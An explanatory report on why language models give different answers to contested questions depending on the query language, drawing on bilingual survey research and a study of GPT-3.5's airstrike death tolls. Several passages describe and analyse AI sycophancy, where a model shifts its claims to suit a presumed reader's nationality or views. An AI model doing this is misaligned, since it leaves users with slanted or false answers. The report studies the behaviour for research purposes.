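# Why a language model answers contested questions differently depending on the language of the query

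## The problem and the explanations on offer

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from a very large body of writing in many languages. People put questions to them in dozens of those languages, and the answer sometimes depends on the language used. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether Crimea is a territory of Russia or of Ukraine. GPT-4 answered Russia when asked in Russian, with a note on the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. It answered Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian, with a note that the annexation was illegal.

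Models newer than GPT-4 also show this behaviour. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of answers about the war in Ukraine changes with the language in all three models tested, and that the differences extend well beyond Russian and Ukrainian. But *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which compared answers in Switzerland's national languages, found that language barely mattered for GPT-5.4 and Claude, while it changed the political leaning of Mistral's and Llama's answers.

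### What counts as an inconsistency

The query language is the language in which someone asks a model a question. Cross-lingual inconsistency is a difference in what a model asserts, such as a number, country, name or judgement, when asked the same question in two languages. A Japanese reply that is more formal than the English one but asserts the same thing is not inconsistent with it.

A refusal differs from a changed answer. A model that answers in German and declines in Italian has made only one assertion, so there is no second one to compare it with. Counting refusals as changed answers would combine two behaviours that may have different causes. Uneven refusal can still do harm, and it is erratic. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, adding context to a question made Google's Gemini refuse less and xAI's Grok refuse more.

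Chance is harder to rule out. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can contradict itself within one language. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the example of Kreeda Bharti, an organisation founded in 1992 whose Wikipedia article exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets the year right in Hindi and often gets it wrong in Hebrew. Over repeated runs, however, its answers were scattered around the right year, averaging 1991.7 with a spread of about eight years. Comparing a single Hebrew answer with the Hindi one could therefore wrongly suggest that the model could produce the year only in Hindi. Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question and compared the averages. They estimated that on 90 to 95 per cent of the questions in two benchmarks, the gap between languages came from this kind of scatter rather than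 a real shift. Switching off the randomness does not solve the problem, because the model then gave the same wrong year, 1986, every time.

Those benchmarks contain ordinary, undisputed facts, so they don't show that nine tenths of the disagreement about Crimea is noise. To show that the query language affects the answer, a researcher has to collect repeated answers in each language and show that the centre of those answers differs between languages. This is most important for languages with little training text, where *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found significantly more variation from run to run.

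### Four kinds of contested question

A contested question is one to which organised groups, usually states or nations, give incompatible answers. These questions differ in what would settle them, so "inconsistent" means different things for different questions.

A disputed death toll from an airstrike has one true value, even if nobody will ever know it. If a model gives 20 in one language and 60 in another, at least one group of readers gets a false answer.

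The ownership of Crimea is a disputed legal or political status that no measurement can settle, although some related facts are plain, such as who governs it and which governments recognise the claim. Li and colleagues contrast such disputes with customs, because a person can accept that brides wear different colours in different countries, but one state's claim to a territory excludes its rival's. They therefore scored how far a model's answers agree with a reference source and with one another, and avoided the word "accuracy". Of the 251 disputed territories in their dataset, 90 have no single recognised controller. Two answers that name different owners without qualification contradict each other, but a judge must decide whether ownership depends on control or recognition before marking either one false.

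Whether Popov or Marconi invented the radio is disputed. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such questions have no single correct answer. Several people may have earned part of the credit, so a model can give true answers in two languages and still be inconsistent, and possibly at fault, because one answer omits a person the other names.

The last kind of question calls for an evaluation, such as whether immigration does a country more good than harm. Such questions may have no correct answer. *Clash of Languages* (2026) has the model write out both sides of an argument in a given language, then measures where its open-ended answer in that language falls between them. The model is inconsistent if that position changes with the language. Whether this is a defect depends on whether one thinks a model should hold the same position in every language.

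Real questions combine these kinds. The answer to "Is China an autocracy?" depends partly on how officials gain and lose office and partly on how one judges that arrangement.

### How a model learns several languages

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words drawn from a fixed list. The list for *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented Swiss model, has 131,072 entries. Developers build these lists from text that is mostly English, so the same content breaks into more tokens in other languages, as *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) explains. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's list and about 4.5 times as many with the lists of two open models. The effect on names matters most here. "Marconi" in Latin letters and "Маркони" in Cyrillic share no tokens, so the model cannot infer from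 the spelling that they are the same man.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text that is divided very unequally among languages. English made up 89.7 per cent of the training text of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. *Apertus* gives about 40 per cent to other languages, which is an unusually large share. *TokEval* (2026) used a training mix that imitates the usual imbalance, with 18 per cent of the bytes in Russian and 0.1 per cent in Tamil.

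Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes how the model answers users. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, describe this stage as still predominantly English-centric. They ran 220 small training experiments on mathematics and on calling software tools. Models trained on English plus one other language outperformed those trained on English alone about three times in four, even when tested in a third language. Training in English therefore carries over to other languages, but usually less well than training that includes a second language. The experiments did not cover politics, so they don't show whether a habit of giving balanced political answers carries over equally well.

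A model can also hold a fact and fail to produce it. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. At each layer, or stage of the computation, they converted the model's internal state into the most likely words. In the middle layers the top word was "Ottawa", in English. In the last few layers, which turn the content into the query language, the answer became the Chinese word for Toronto.

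Newer models also fail to retrieve some facts they have learned. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, told models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o to consider where a fact comes from, choose a language to work in, and then translate the answer back. This raised correct answers by 15 to 16 percentage points over a direct reply, while reasoning in the query language raised them by only 6 to 7. The models received no new information, so they must already have stored the missing facts.

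How well a model transfers knowledge between languages depends a good deal on whether they share a script. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found that a model is 12 to 13 points more likely to answer correctly when the question is in the same script as the fact's home language. Sharing a language family had no significant additional effect. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer in Indonesian everything it knew from German, which also uses the Latin script, but its transfer score from Portuguese to Japanese was 23.5 out of 100.

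Some facts that a model learns in one language don't carry over to another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by removing selected facts from a model's Persian training text while leaving what it had learned in English. Only a small fraction of that knowledge appeared in the model's Persian answers. A model's Persian answers therefore depend heavily on what people have written in Persian.

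### Five explanations

The corpus explanation is that answers differ because writers in each language make different claims in the training text. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with the Aegean islands. Turkish documents may more often back Turkey's position and Greek documents Greece's, and a prompt in either language makes the model rely more on text in that language. Neither that study nor *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, which suggests wartime propaganda as a possible source, counted the documents. Guey and colleagues also offer the corpus explanation as an interpretation. It is the obvious explanation, but it needs better evidence.

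On the audience explanation, the model takes the language as a sign of who is asking and fits the answer to that person. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, start from the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American, for whom the answer is brown; "colour" suggests a black and white ball. They make the idea exact. Let B be the user's background and Y the model's response. The model personalises if there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which

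P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the background and holds the meaning of the question fixed. Since nobody can reach into a model and set B directly, they rewrite the question in another group's style and compare the responses. The method works for "color" and "colour". It runs into trouble with Russian and Ukrainian, because a change of language alters the apparent reader and also the body of text on which the model draws. A difference in Y could come from either. Much of the difficulty of the subject is in that confound, and it has a counterpart in research on bilingual people, who answer some survey questions differently in each of their languages.

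Sycophancy is changing what one asserts to match what the user seems to believe or want to hear. Li and colleagues interpret their territorial results as an instance of it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgement. The audience explanation does not require that loss. A model that tells an American "brown" has adapted its answer to the reader and kept its independent judgement. The same is true if it mentions Popov to a Russian because Russians will expect to hear of him, but dropping Marconi because Russians would rather not hear of him is sycophancy. Sycophancy triggered by the query language is therefore a special case of the audience explanation, and evidence that a model guesses who its reader is does not by itself show that it is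 sycophantic.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not clearly separated sycophancy from personalisation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) does offer a workable distinction for politics, where a model can recognise a user's views and still introduce others. Sycophancy is also harder to measure on contested questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) requires ground truth about the user's claim to identify sycophancy, since agreeing with a correct claim is merely helpful. A casualty count has a ground truth in principle. For the dispute over Crimea, which has none, a researcher would have to show that the model gives up a judgement it makes when it has no hint of who is reading.

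In a recall failure, the model cannot retrieve a fact in one language and fills the gap with something else, as Llama 2 did with Toronto. This surely explains many inconsistencies about obscure matters. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* observes that as models improve, inconsistency moves to harder tasks and rarer facts. But the status of Crimea is not obscure, and recall failure does not explain why the answer favors the side of the people who speak the language of the query.

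Finally, the translation or wording explanation is that the two questions may not have meant the same thing. Russian officials speak of Crimea's "reunification" and Ukrainian officials of its "occupation", so a translator who picks the usual term in each language biases the query. Loaded wording also affects answers within a single language. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), politically loaded terms moved the stance of open-weight models by 0.88 points on average, and loaded premises by 1.22.

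### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be true at once, even for the same question, but they predict different results in four tests. The predictions below are this report's own inferences from the definitions above, not findings of any of the works named.

| Explanation | Does a base model show the effect? | Does naming the user's nationality in English reproduce it? | Does it spread to languages with a shared script? | Does it survive paraphrase? |
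|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Yes, fully | No, or only weakly | Partly, as claims leak more easily within a script | Yes |
| Audience | Weakly, since a base model has no user to serve | Yes | No, it follows the community of speakers | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Hardly; post-training should strengthen it | Yes, and more so if the user states a view | No, it follows the presumed opinion | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | Yes, answers agree within a script and break between scripts | Unreliably, the answers scatter |
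| Translation or wording | Yes | No | No, it depends on the particular words | No, a neutral rewording removes it |

The script test counts against explaining the opening example as a pure failure of recall. Russian and Ukrainian are both written in Cyrillic, so such a failure should not have produced different answers in the two languages, yet GPT-4 gave different answers that matched the two sides of the dispute. This evidence comes from a single pair of answers.

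Some of the cells are less certain than they look. A base model has no user, but it continues a text in keeping with whoever seems to have written it, and a question in Russian suggests a Russian author. An effect in a base model therefore favours the corpus explanation but doesn't rule out that the model is responding to a guess about the author. The nationality test best separates the corpus and audience explanations, but it is also imperfect, because an English prompt that mentions a Russian user may bring out what English-language writers say Russians believe. A null result would count heavily against the audience explanation. A positive result would show that a cue about the reader is enough to change the answer, but would leave open whether the query language works through the same cue.

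## How bilingual people answer surveys in each of their languages

By the late 1960s psychologists had found that bilingual people sometimes answer the same questionnaire differently in each of their languages. When an interviewer switches from English to Spanish, the respondent may recall different memories, but may also form a different idea of who is asking and what that person would like to hear. The same confound affects the Russian and Ukrainian queries to GPT-4. Over several decades, survey researchers have developed separate theories for these possibilities and a few experiments that help to distinguish them.

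### Why researchers assign the language

Many surveys let people choose which language to answer in. Pérez, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered* that, across national surveys in the United States, Latinos who answer in English know more about American politics and express stronger views about it than those who answer in Spanish. But people who choose English probably already differ from those who choose Spanish. For example, they may have gone to school in the United States and followed the news in English. Researchers can adjust for such differences statistically, but only for the ones they measured.

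Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, describes a 1995 study in which Hong Kong managers surveyed in English answered differently from those surveyed in Chinese. However, the English group was also closer to American managers in age, years of employment, rank and company size, and the analysis did not account for this.

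To isolate the effect of language, researchers recruit people who know both languages well and randomly assign each person one version of the survey. The two groups are then alike on average in everything except the language, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would allow, the language must be the reason. Random assignment can't show how much of the difference comes from the language's grammar, its associations or the wording of the translation, and most of the arguments in this field are about that.

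Researchers also have to decide whether to survey each person once or twice. In a between-person design, each respondent answers in one language and the researcher compares groups. In a within-person design, everyone answers in both languages. This needs fewer people, but they may remember their first answers and try to be consistent. Leaving a few weeks between the two surveys reduces that problem but gives people time to change their minds. These problems may be why the older within-person studies that Harzing reviews disagree. Three found a difference between languages, one of them only in a subgroup, and three found none. Four of the five between-person studies found a difference.

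The between-person design can also miss effects that cancel out. If half the respondents trust parliament more in Dutch and the other half trust it less, two random groups will have the same average and the researcher will see no effect. Researchers don't have to choose between the designs when they study a language model, since they can ask it the same question in each language in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't affect the second.

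### Accessibility

According to the leading theory, most people have few ready-made opinions about public affairs. When asked about a mask mandate, a person recalls some considerations, such as facts, values and things heard on the news. These bring related considerations to mind, and the person forms an answer from them. How easily a consideration comes to mind is called its accessibility. People recall things more easily in the language in which they learned them, so a bilingual person recalls different considerations when asked in Spanish than when asked in English.

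Suppose a woman has heard eight arguments for masks and two against in English, and three of each in Spanish. She will probably sound more supportive of masks when surveyed in English, although she has the same beliefs in memory when surveyed in either language.

If this is right, the language of a survey should matter most for topics people learned about in that language. Experiments on identity fit this prediction. Pérez and colleagues report that bilingual Latinos express stronger American and Latino identities, and weaker identities as Mexicans, Cubans or Puerto Ricans, when assigned to answer in English. People learn the category "Latino" in the United States, so they associate it with English.

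Stronger evidence comes from Kenya. Rhee and Yang (2023), in *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, randomly assigned Kenyans to an online questionnaire in English or Swahili and analysed 1,549 replies. Both are official languages and schools teach both, but the laws and leading newspapers are mostly in English, while Swahili is the language of markets and trade unions. The English group scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a quiz about matters such as the name of the interior minister and the length of a presidential term. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the English group did better than about 62 per cent of the Swahili group. The English group also reported more interest in politics, by 0.51 standard deviations.

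Poorer understanding of the questions in the Swahili group does not seem to explain the result. If it did, people with good Swahili should have matched people with good English, and they didn't. The English version also didn't help people whose English was weak. This comparison is less secure than the main result because fluency was not randomly assigned, and fluent English speakers are probably better educated. Rhee and Yang also dropped people who did not finish or who failed a simple knowledge check, which could unbalance the groups if they dropped more people from one than the other.

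The political scientists Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits extended the theory from what people have learned in a language to features of the language itself. Russian nouns have grammatical gender, unlike Estonian nouns, so speaking Russian might make people think more about the distinction between men and women. In *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*, they tested this in Estonia, where many people speak both languages. They assigned 1,200 bilinguals to answer in one language or the other, and those who answered in Estonian expressed more liberal attitudes.

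In a review of the book *Voicing Politics*, Gross (2023) describes the differences between bilingual people's answers in their two languages as small. People were slightly more likely to agree that women are more emotional and men more rational when answering in Russian. A follow-up with 262 respondents mostly gave the same result.

The status of a language may matter too. *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (Pérez and Tavits, 2018) reports two experiments in which bilingual adults answered in a majority or a minority language. Those answering in the minority language ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue and were more likely to identify the anti-minority party correctly. In Kenya, by contrast, people had scored better on the quiz in the language of government. Which language helps people answer correctly therefore depends on the fact they are asked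 about, as accessibility would predict. But the wording of the question could also explain the minority-language result, a possibility that is part of the dispute over the book.

### Accommodation

In 1980 the psychologists Yang and Bond proposed a different process, called accommodation. People who learn a second language pick up some of the attitudes that go with it, and when they answer in that language they shift towards its speakers' norms, usually without noticing. If accommodation happens, people from different countries should give more similar answers when they all answer in English.

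Harzing tested this with 3,419 students in 24 countries. In each country, half the students got a questionnaire in English and half in their own language. Most countries handed out both versions in the same class, though in some, whole classes received one version. The questions covered cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing elective courses. For each of the 68 items, Harzing calculated an F-value, which compares the differences between countries with the spread of answers inside each country. The F-value was lower in English for 64 items, significantly for 58 of them.

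The drop varied widely between items. For the statement that people should work hard and sacrifice enjoyment to accomplish important things, the F-value fell from 19.1 to 3.4. For choosing a course because one expects a high mark, it fell from 16.9 to 15.7, which was not a significant change.

A lower F-value does not prove accommodation, because students who misread a statement in English will answer more haphazardly, which also lowers it. A more direct test is whether the answers move towards those of native speakers. *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (Harzing, 2004), an earlier analysis of 14 countries from the same project, used British students as the point of comparison. It also standardised each student's answers to remove habits such as ticking only the ends of the scale. Language made a significant difference in 46 of 106 comparisons, and in 42 of those the English answers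 were closer to the British ones. About half of the comparisons on values and jobs showed an effect, compared with 5 of 21 on elective courses.

The four exceptions include students in Chile and Russia, who attached more importance to service in a job when they answered in English, which took them further from the British students. Harzing classes such cases as ethnic affirmation, in which people addressed in a foreign language stress what is distinctive about their own group.

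The figure of 42 out of 46 probably overstates the support for the theory. Harzing only included comparisons in which the native-language answers already differed from the British ones. Some of those differences will have been partly due to chance, so a second group of students from the same country would tend to answer more like the British whatever language they read. Such chance differences do not explain why so many comparisons showed a language effect. The British sample was also a weak reference point because it was a single group of first-year students with an average age of 19, about three years below the overall average.

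Part of the effect may come from the answer scale. A later account of this research, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), reports that answering in English reduced the differences between countries less on a seven-point scale than on a five-point one. On the seven-point scale the reduction was very small and significant in only a quarter of cases. If people were adopting English-speaking norms, it is hard to see why adding two answer options would weaken the effect so much.

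### Accessibility against accommodation

Pérez and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in an experiment on COVID-19 rules, and registered their predictions beforehand. Because earlier research had linked Spanish with collectivist norms, which put the community before the individual, the researchers predicted that Latinos would support measures such as mask mandates more strongly when answering in Spanish.

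Accessibility gave reason to expect the opposite, because most of the information was in English. Between January 2020 and June 2022, three English-language American television networks averaged about 754 evening news segments on COVID-19, while two Spanish-language networks averaged about 475. Misinformation was also more common in Spanish.

The experiment involved 1,645 Latinos who said they were very or completely fluent in both languages. Researchers randomly assigned each participant an interview language and a message from the US public health agency, which appealed either to the reader's own health or to the health of the community. Participants then gave their opinions on a mask mandate, limits on crowds, proof of vaccination and quarantine for infected travellers.

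The prediction was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, support was 6.3 points lower in Spanish than in English when both groups read the message about their own health. It was 5.2 points lower among those who read the community message in Spanish. Both estimates have a standard error of 2.0. In English, the appeal to the community made no difference.

This result counts against accommodation, at least as Pérez and colleagues tested it, but they warn against treating it as proof of accessibility. Accessibility was their null hypothesis, so the result favored it by default. They also point out that two years of the pandemic may have worn people out.

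Average support was about 60, so a fall of six points takes people towards the middle of the scale. They may have supported the measures less in Spanish, or they may have had less to say about them and given a more lukewarm answer. Accessibility could explain either result, so this experiment could not easily have refuted the accessibility explanation.

A second analysis adjusted for how participants had rated the measures before reading the message. The only reliable difference was then much smaller, a drop of 1.6 points among people who read the community message in Spanish. But participants had given those earlier ratings in their assigned language too, so the adjustment removes most of the effect the language had already had, and the 1.6 points mainly reflect the effect of the message.

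### Social desirability

People may also adjust their answers to suit the questioner, which is called social desirability bias. The language of a survey can trigger this bias by hinting at who the questioner is. Unlike accommodation, it doesn't require respondents to have absorbed anyone's norms, only to guess what the questioner approves of. This makes it the human process closest to sycophancy in a model.

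In Kenya, a questionnaire in English might seem to come from the government. Rhee and Yang found that people given the English version reported 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations more voting and attendance at meetings, and 0.15 standard deviations less participation in demonstrations. They were also less likely to agree that an elected leader's main responsibility is to help the home community, and less likely to describe their own ethnic group as poor or unfairly treated. A cautious person might give all of these answers to an official. But language had no effect on whether people felt more Kenyan than ethnic, or on how much political influence they thought their group had.

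Rhee and Yang nevertheless attribute the answers about voting and protest mainly to what each language brings to mind, because the effect appeared only among people with good English. People with poor English can still recognise the language and guess that an official is asking, so a effect caused by that guess would be expected to appear among them too. The inference is reasonable, but it again relies on comparing people who differ in more than fluency.

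Other results are harder to explain by social desirability. Wanting to please a questioner doesn't help a respondent name the interior minister, and a Latino who wanted to please an English-speaking questioner would be unlikely to claim a stronger Latino identity in English than in Spanish. The best evidence for social desirability therefore concerns a few sensitive items, and even those have other possible explanations.

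### When the question itself works differently

All three theories take it for granted that the question measures the same thing in both languages. A simple model of a survey answer shows what could go wrong:

y = τ + λη + ε

Here y is the answer, η is the attitude the researcher wants to measure, λ is how strongly the answer depends on that attitude, τ is the level from which the answer starts, and ε is random error. If changing the language alters η, the respondents' attitudes really differ. If it alters τ or λ, two people with the same attitude will give different answers because the question works differently, which is called differential item functioning. For example, if the Spanish phrase for "strongly agree" sounds more emphatic than the English one, fewer people will choose it in Spanish, even if their attitudes are the same. Pérez (2011) observed that research on Latino opinion generally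 used methods that could not separate the two cases, and proposed a statistical model to do so.

Researchers have since looked for the problem in four studies, randomly assigning 3,026 bilingual Latinos to English or Spanish forms. They found differential item functioning in questions about identity, political attitudes and political knowledge. On some scales, including one on immigration, the low answers were easier to choose in one language and the high answers in the other. More careful translation might not have removed the bias, because judgements of translation quality did not predict its size and it also appeared in questions with hardly any text.

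Respondents seldom point out such problems. *The Essential Role of Language in Survey Research* (Sha and Gabel, 2020) describes a study in which interviewers asked deliberately faulty questions. People asked for clarification more often in Korean or Spanish than in English, but few did so in any language. Most people choose a meaning that seems plausible to them and answer the question on that basis.

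Even with random assignment, differential item functioning is hard to separate from accessibility. Random groups should hold the same attitudes on average, but answering in Spanish may bring different considerations to mind and so change the attitudes people report. A researcher who assumes the groups' attitudes are still the same will attribute every difference in their answers to the questions. The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when all the items on a scale shift together.

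Before comparing answers, Zavala-Rojas (2018), in *Exploring Language Effects in Cross-cultural Survey Research*, tested whether the questions measured the same things in the same way in both languages. The respondents were 255 bilingual members of an immigrant panel sampled from the Dutch population register. They answered questions in Dutch about trust in institutions and satisfaction with politics and the economy. After unrelated questions on subjects such as nature preservation and the royal succession, they answered the first set again in Arabic, English, German, Turkish or Papiamento, a creole of the Dutch Caribbean. The test found no difference between Dutch and the second language in the questions' intercepts (τ) or loadings (λ).

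The averages were similar in both languages. On an 11-point scale, satisfaction was 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the second language, and the felt need for change in politics and the economy was 6.98 and 6.81. Both differences are below 0.55, the smallest that Zavala-Rojas had decided to count. Both Dutch figures are slightly further from the middle of the scale, which accessibility might predict for people who follow Dutch politics in Dutch, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence for it.

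Individual answers were less stable. If language made no difference, people's trust measured in Dutch should correlate perfectly with their trust measured in the second language, once the model has removed random error. The correlation was 0.78 for trust and 0.79 for satisfaction. For the need for change, it was 0.64 in the questions on institutions and 0.71 in those on politics and the economy. Some people evidently scored higher in the second language and others lower, and these differences largely cancelled out. Zavala-Rojas concludes that people drew on different associations in each language.

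That conclusion goes further than the design allows. No group answered twice in Dutch, so the correlation without a change of language is unknown. Boredom or second thoughts could lower it, and memory of the first answers could raise it. Everyone also answered in Dutch first. The finding about averages is more secure, but the sample was too small to analyse the five languages separately, so a shift among Turkish speakers could have hidden an opposite shift among German speakers.

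### The dispute over *Voicing Politics*

Anderson (2025) fiercely criticizes Pérez and Tavits's book, *Voicing Politics*. Anderson accepts that the experiments prove that a change of language can alter answers, but disputes the book's explanation and attributes the effect to context. Anderson argues that every language leaves some meaning unspoken for the listener to supply, and that what it leaves out varies between languages. Respondents interviewed in Estonian therefore fill in different things before they answer than those interviewed in Russian.

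Anderson rejects each of the book's three Estonian claims. Anderson argues that the claim about gender conflicts with the book's own evidence. The second claim is that people are more willing to pay now for later benefits when they speak Estonian, which does not require a separate future tense, than when they speak Russian, which does. Anderson objects that both languages also express the future through aspect, the grammatical marking of whether an action is complete.

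The third objection concerns a question that asked respondents to name the "most nationalist" party in Estonia. According to Anderson, every Russian word for "nationalist" suggests "anti-Russian". Russian speakers would be alert to that suggestion whether or not they belonged to a minority.

If Anderson is right about the word, people who answered in Russian had an easier quiz. This would be differential item functioning, and it would seriously weaken the finding about the anti-minority party. It would not explain why people also ranked ethnic relations as more important when they answered in the minority language, or affect the Kenyan results, which come from other questions and languages.

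*Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, an earlier paper by Pérez and Tavits, partly answers the question about the future tense. It reports that the difference between Estonian and Russian disappeared when a policy had no obvious connection with time. A theory about tense predicts this. Anderson's theory can also explain it, but only if the unspoken context happens to differ between the two languages for policies about the future and not for other policies.

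Anderson's case against grammar is still a good one because the experiments can't isolate the effect of gender. Estonian differs from Russian in gender, tense and political status, and in the news and conversation that people associate with it. Random assignment shows only the combined effect of these differences. Pérez and Tavits support their claim about gender with a survey of 170,000 people in 90 countries, as Gross describes. But those people were not randomly assigned their languages, so their answers may differ because of other differences between the groups, a problem the experiments had solved. Randomised experiments in many pairs of languages, some differing in gender and others not, would be a much better test.

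Tavits has drawn policy advice from the theory. In *Voicing Politics* (2022), a WashU article about the book, Tavits recommends that policymakers in some countries stress the more immediate threats of climate change. If grammar is not the cause, the Estonian experiments don't support this advice, though it may still be sensible.

Anderson also goes too far in concluding that survey research as a whole can reveal only uncontrolled variation in context. The Dutch study found questions that worked the same way in Dutch and in the respondents' other languages, so differences in context evidently don't spoil every question.

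### How large the effects are

Language effects are no longer in serious dispute, and even the book's harshest critic accepts them, but most are modest. Support for COVID-19 rules dropped by about a fifth of a standard deviation, somewhat less than the gap in the Kenyan quiz. The largest effect in these experiments was half a standard deviation, in Kenyans' reported interest in politics, while the same questionnaire produced differences close to zero on ethnic identity. Because the effect depends on the question and on which two languages are compared, an average over all questions would mean little.

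Some of the effects concern matters of fact, such as whether a person voted in the last election. Respondents in Kenya were assigned a language at random, so roughly equal shares of the two groups should have voted, yet the English group reported voting more, by 0.16 standard deviations. Unless the groups became unbalanced as people dropped out, some respondents in at least one group must have misreported whether they voted. Without a record of who actually voted, the experiment can't show which group's answers were closer to the truth.

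## How many people died in an airstrike

Answers about some wartime deaths can be checked against a record. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group in Sweden, keeps a dataset of individual violent events, based largely on international news reports. It lists the date, the village and a best estimate of the deaths for each event. *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025) used this dataset to test GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023.

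A government that carries out an airstrike may want to play down the deaths, and the people it bombs may want to exaggerate them. Steinert and Kazenwadel therefore expected a language model to give lower death tolls when asked in the attacker's language.

### From the event record to the question

The study uses two conflicts in which the sides speak different languages, Israel's with the Palestinians and Turkey's with the Kurds. Models do worse in languages with little training text, so a gap between Turkish and Kurdish alone might only reflect the scarcity of Kurdish writing. Including both conflicts helps test this, because the attacker's language has fewer speakers in the first and more in the second. Hebrew has about 9 million speakers and Arabic has 380 million, while Turkish has 90 to 100 million and Kurmanji, the form of Kurdish in the study, has 15 to 20 million. If the estimates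 are lower in both Hebrew and Turkish, the amount of text is probably not the reason.

For each conflict, the researchers searched the UCDP data for events recorded as airstrikes and drew 50 at random. Each question named the attacker, the date and the place. For example, they asked how many people died in the Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. GPT-3.5 translated the questions, answered each one 50 times in each language with some randomness in its choice of words, and translated the answers back into English. The researchers extracted the numbers by hand, and native speakers checked a random sample of the questions and answers.

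Asking for numbers avoids some problems of comparing translated prose. "Twelve deaths" means the same in any language, while "heavy losses" may sound graver in one than in another. Asking for a number also avoids answer labels such as "strongly agree", which can differ in strength between the languages of a bilingual survey. But the question still needs translating. If GPT-3.5 garbled the name of a village in Kurdish, it may have failed to link the question to what it had learned about the attack.

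The researchers also told the model that it was an expert in quantitative military history, because when they told it to be a helpful assistant, it gave too many inexact answers, and the number of these varied by language. They chose the question wording that most often produced a number. Both choices make sense for the statistics, but they mean the experiment measures what GPT-3.5 guessed when pushed for a figure. An ordinary user might have received a vaguer reply.

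### What the 34 per cent means

GPT-3.5's death toll estimates were 34 ± 11 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The number after the ± is the standard error, and each gap is roughly three times that size.

These percentages are not calculated in the usual way. If A is the average answer in Arabic for one airstrike and H the average in Hebrew, then

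gap = (A − H) / ((A + H) / 2).

Steinert and Kazenwadel averaged this gap over the airstrikes for which the model gave numbers in both languages. They divided by the midpoint of the two figures to make the result less sensitive to extreme cases.

In an invented example, an airstrike kills 5 people, and the answers average 12 deaths in Arabic and 8.5 in Hebrew. The difference of 3.5 is 34 per cent of the midpoint, 10.25. The Hebrew figure is 29 per cent lower than the Arabic one, or equivalently, the Arabic figure is 41 per cent higher than the Hebrew one. *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, describes the Arabic estimates as 34 per cent higher, which understates the difference.

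Not every airstrike fitted the pattern. *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), an earlier version of the study, asked about ten airstrikes per conflict, ten times each. The Arabic figure was higher for eight of the Israeli airstrikes and lower for one, and the Kurdish figure was higher for seven of the Turkish airstrikes and lower for two. For the remaining airstrike in each conflict, ChatGPT gave a number only in the language of the targeted group. The average gap was 27 per cent, and it grew in the larger study. If the finding were due to chance, the gap would more likely have shrunk.

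The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions about what had happened in each attack. The Arabic answers mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. In the other conflict, "terrorist" was only 8 per cent more common in Turkish than in Kurdish. Word counts like these are more prone to translation problems, which numerical answers avoid.

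### Denials

Sometimes GPT-3.5 replied that the attack had not happened, or described a different one. The 34 per cent gap excludes these answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel report 50 of them in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50 per cent.

The total behind these counts is unclear. Fifty questions asked 50 times each make 2,500 answers per language, and 50 zeros among them would hardly move the average that far, so the counts may be percentages. In the 2023 version, which is easier to interpret, Kazenwadel and Steinert found 29 denials or mix-ups out of 100 answers in Hebrew and 38 out of 100 in Turkish, compared with 5 in Arabic and none in Kurdish.

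A chatbot's denial that an airstrike happened can mislead people more than a low death toll does, because they will probably conclude that nobody died. With an ordinary search engine, they would probably still find a report of the attack, even if there are only a few.

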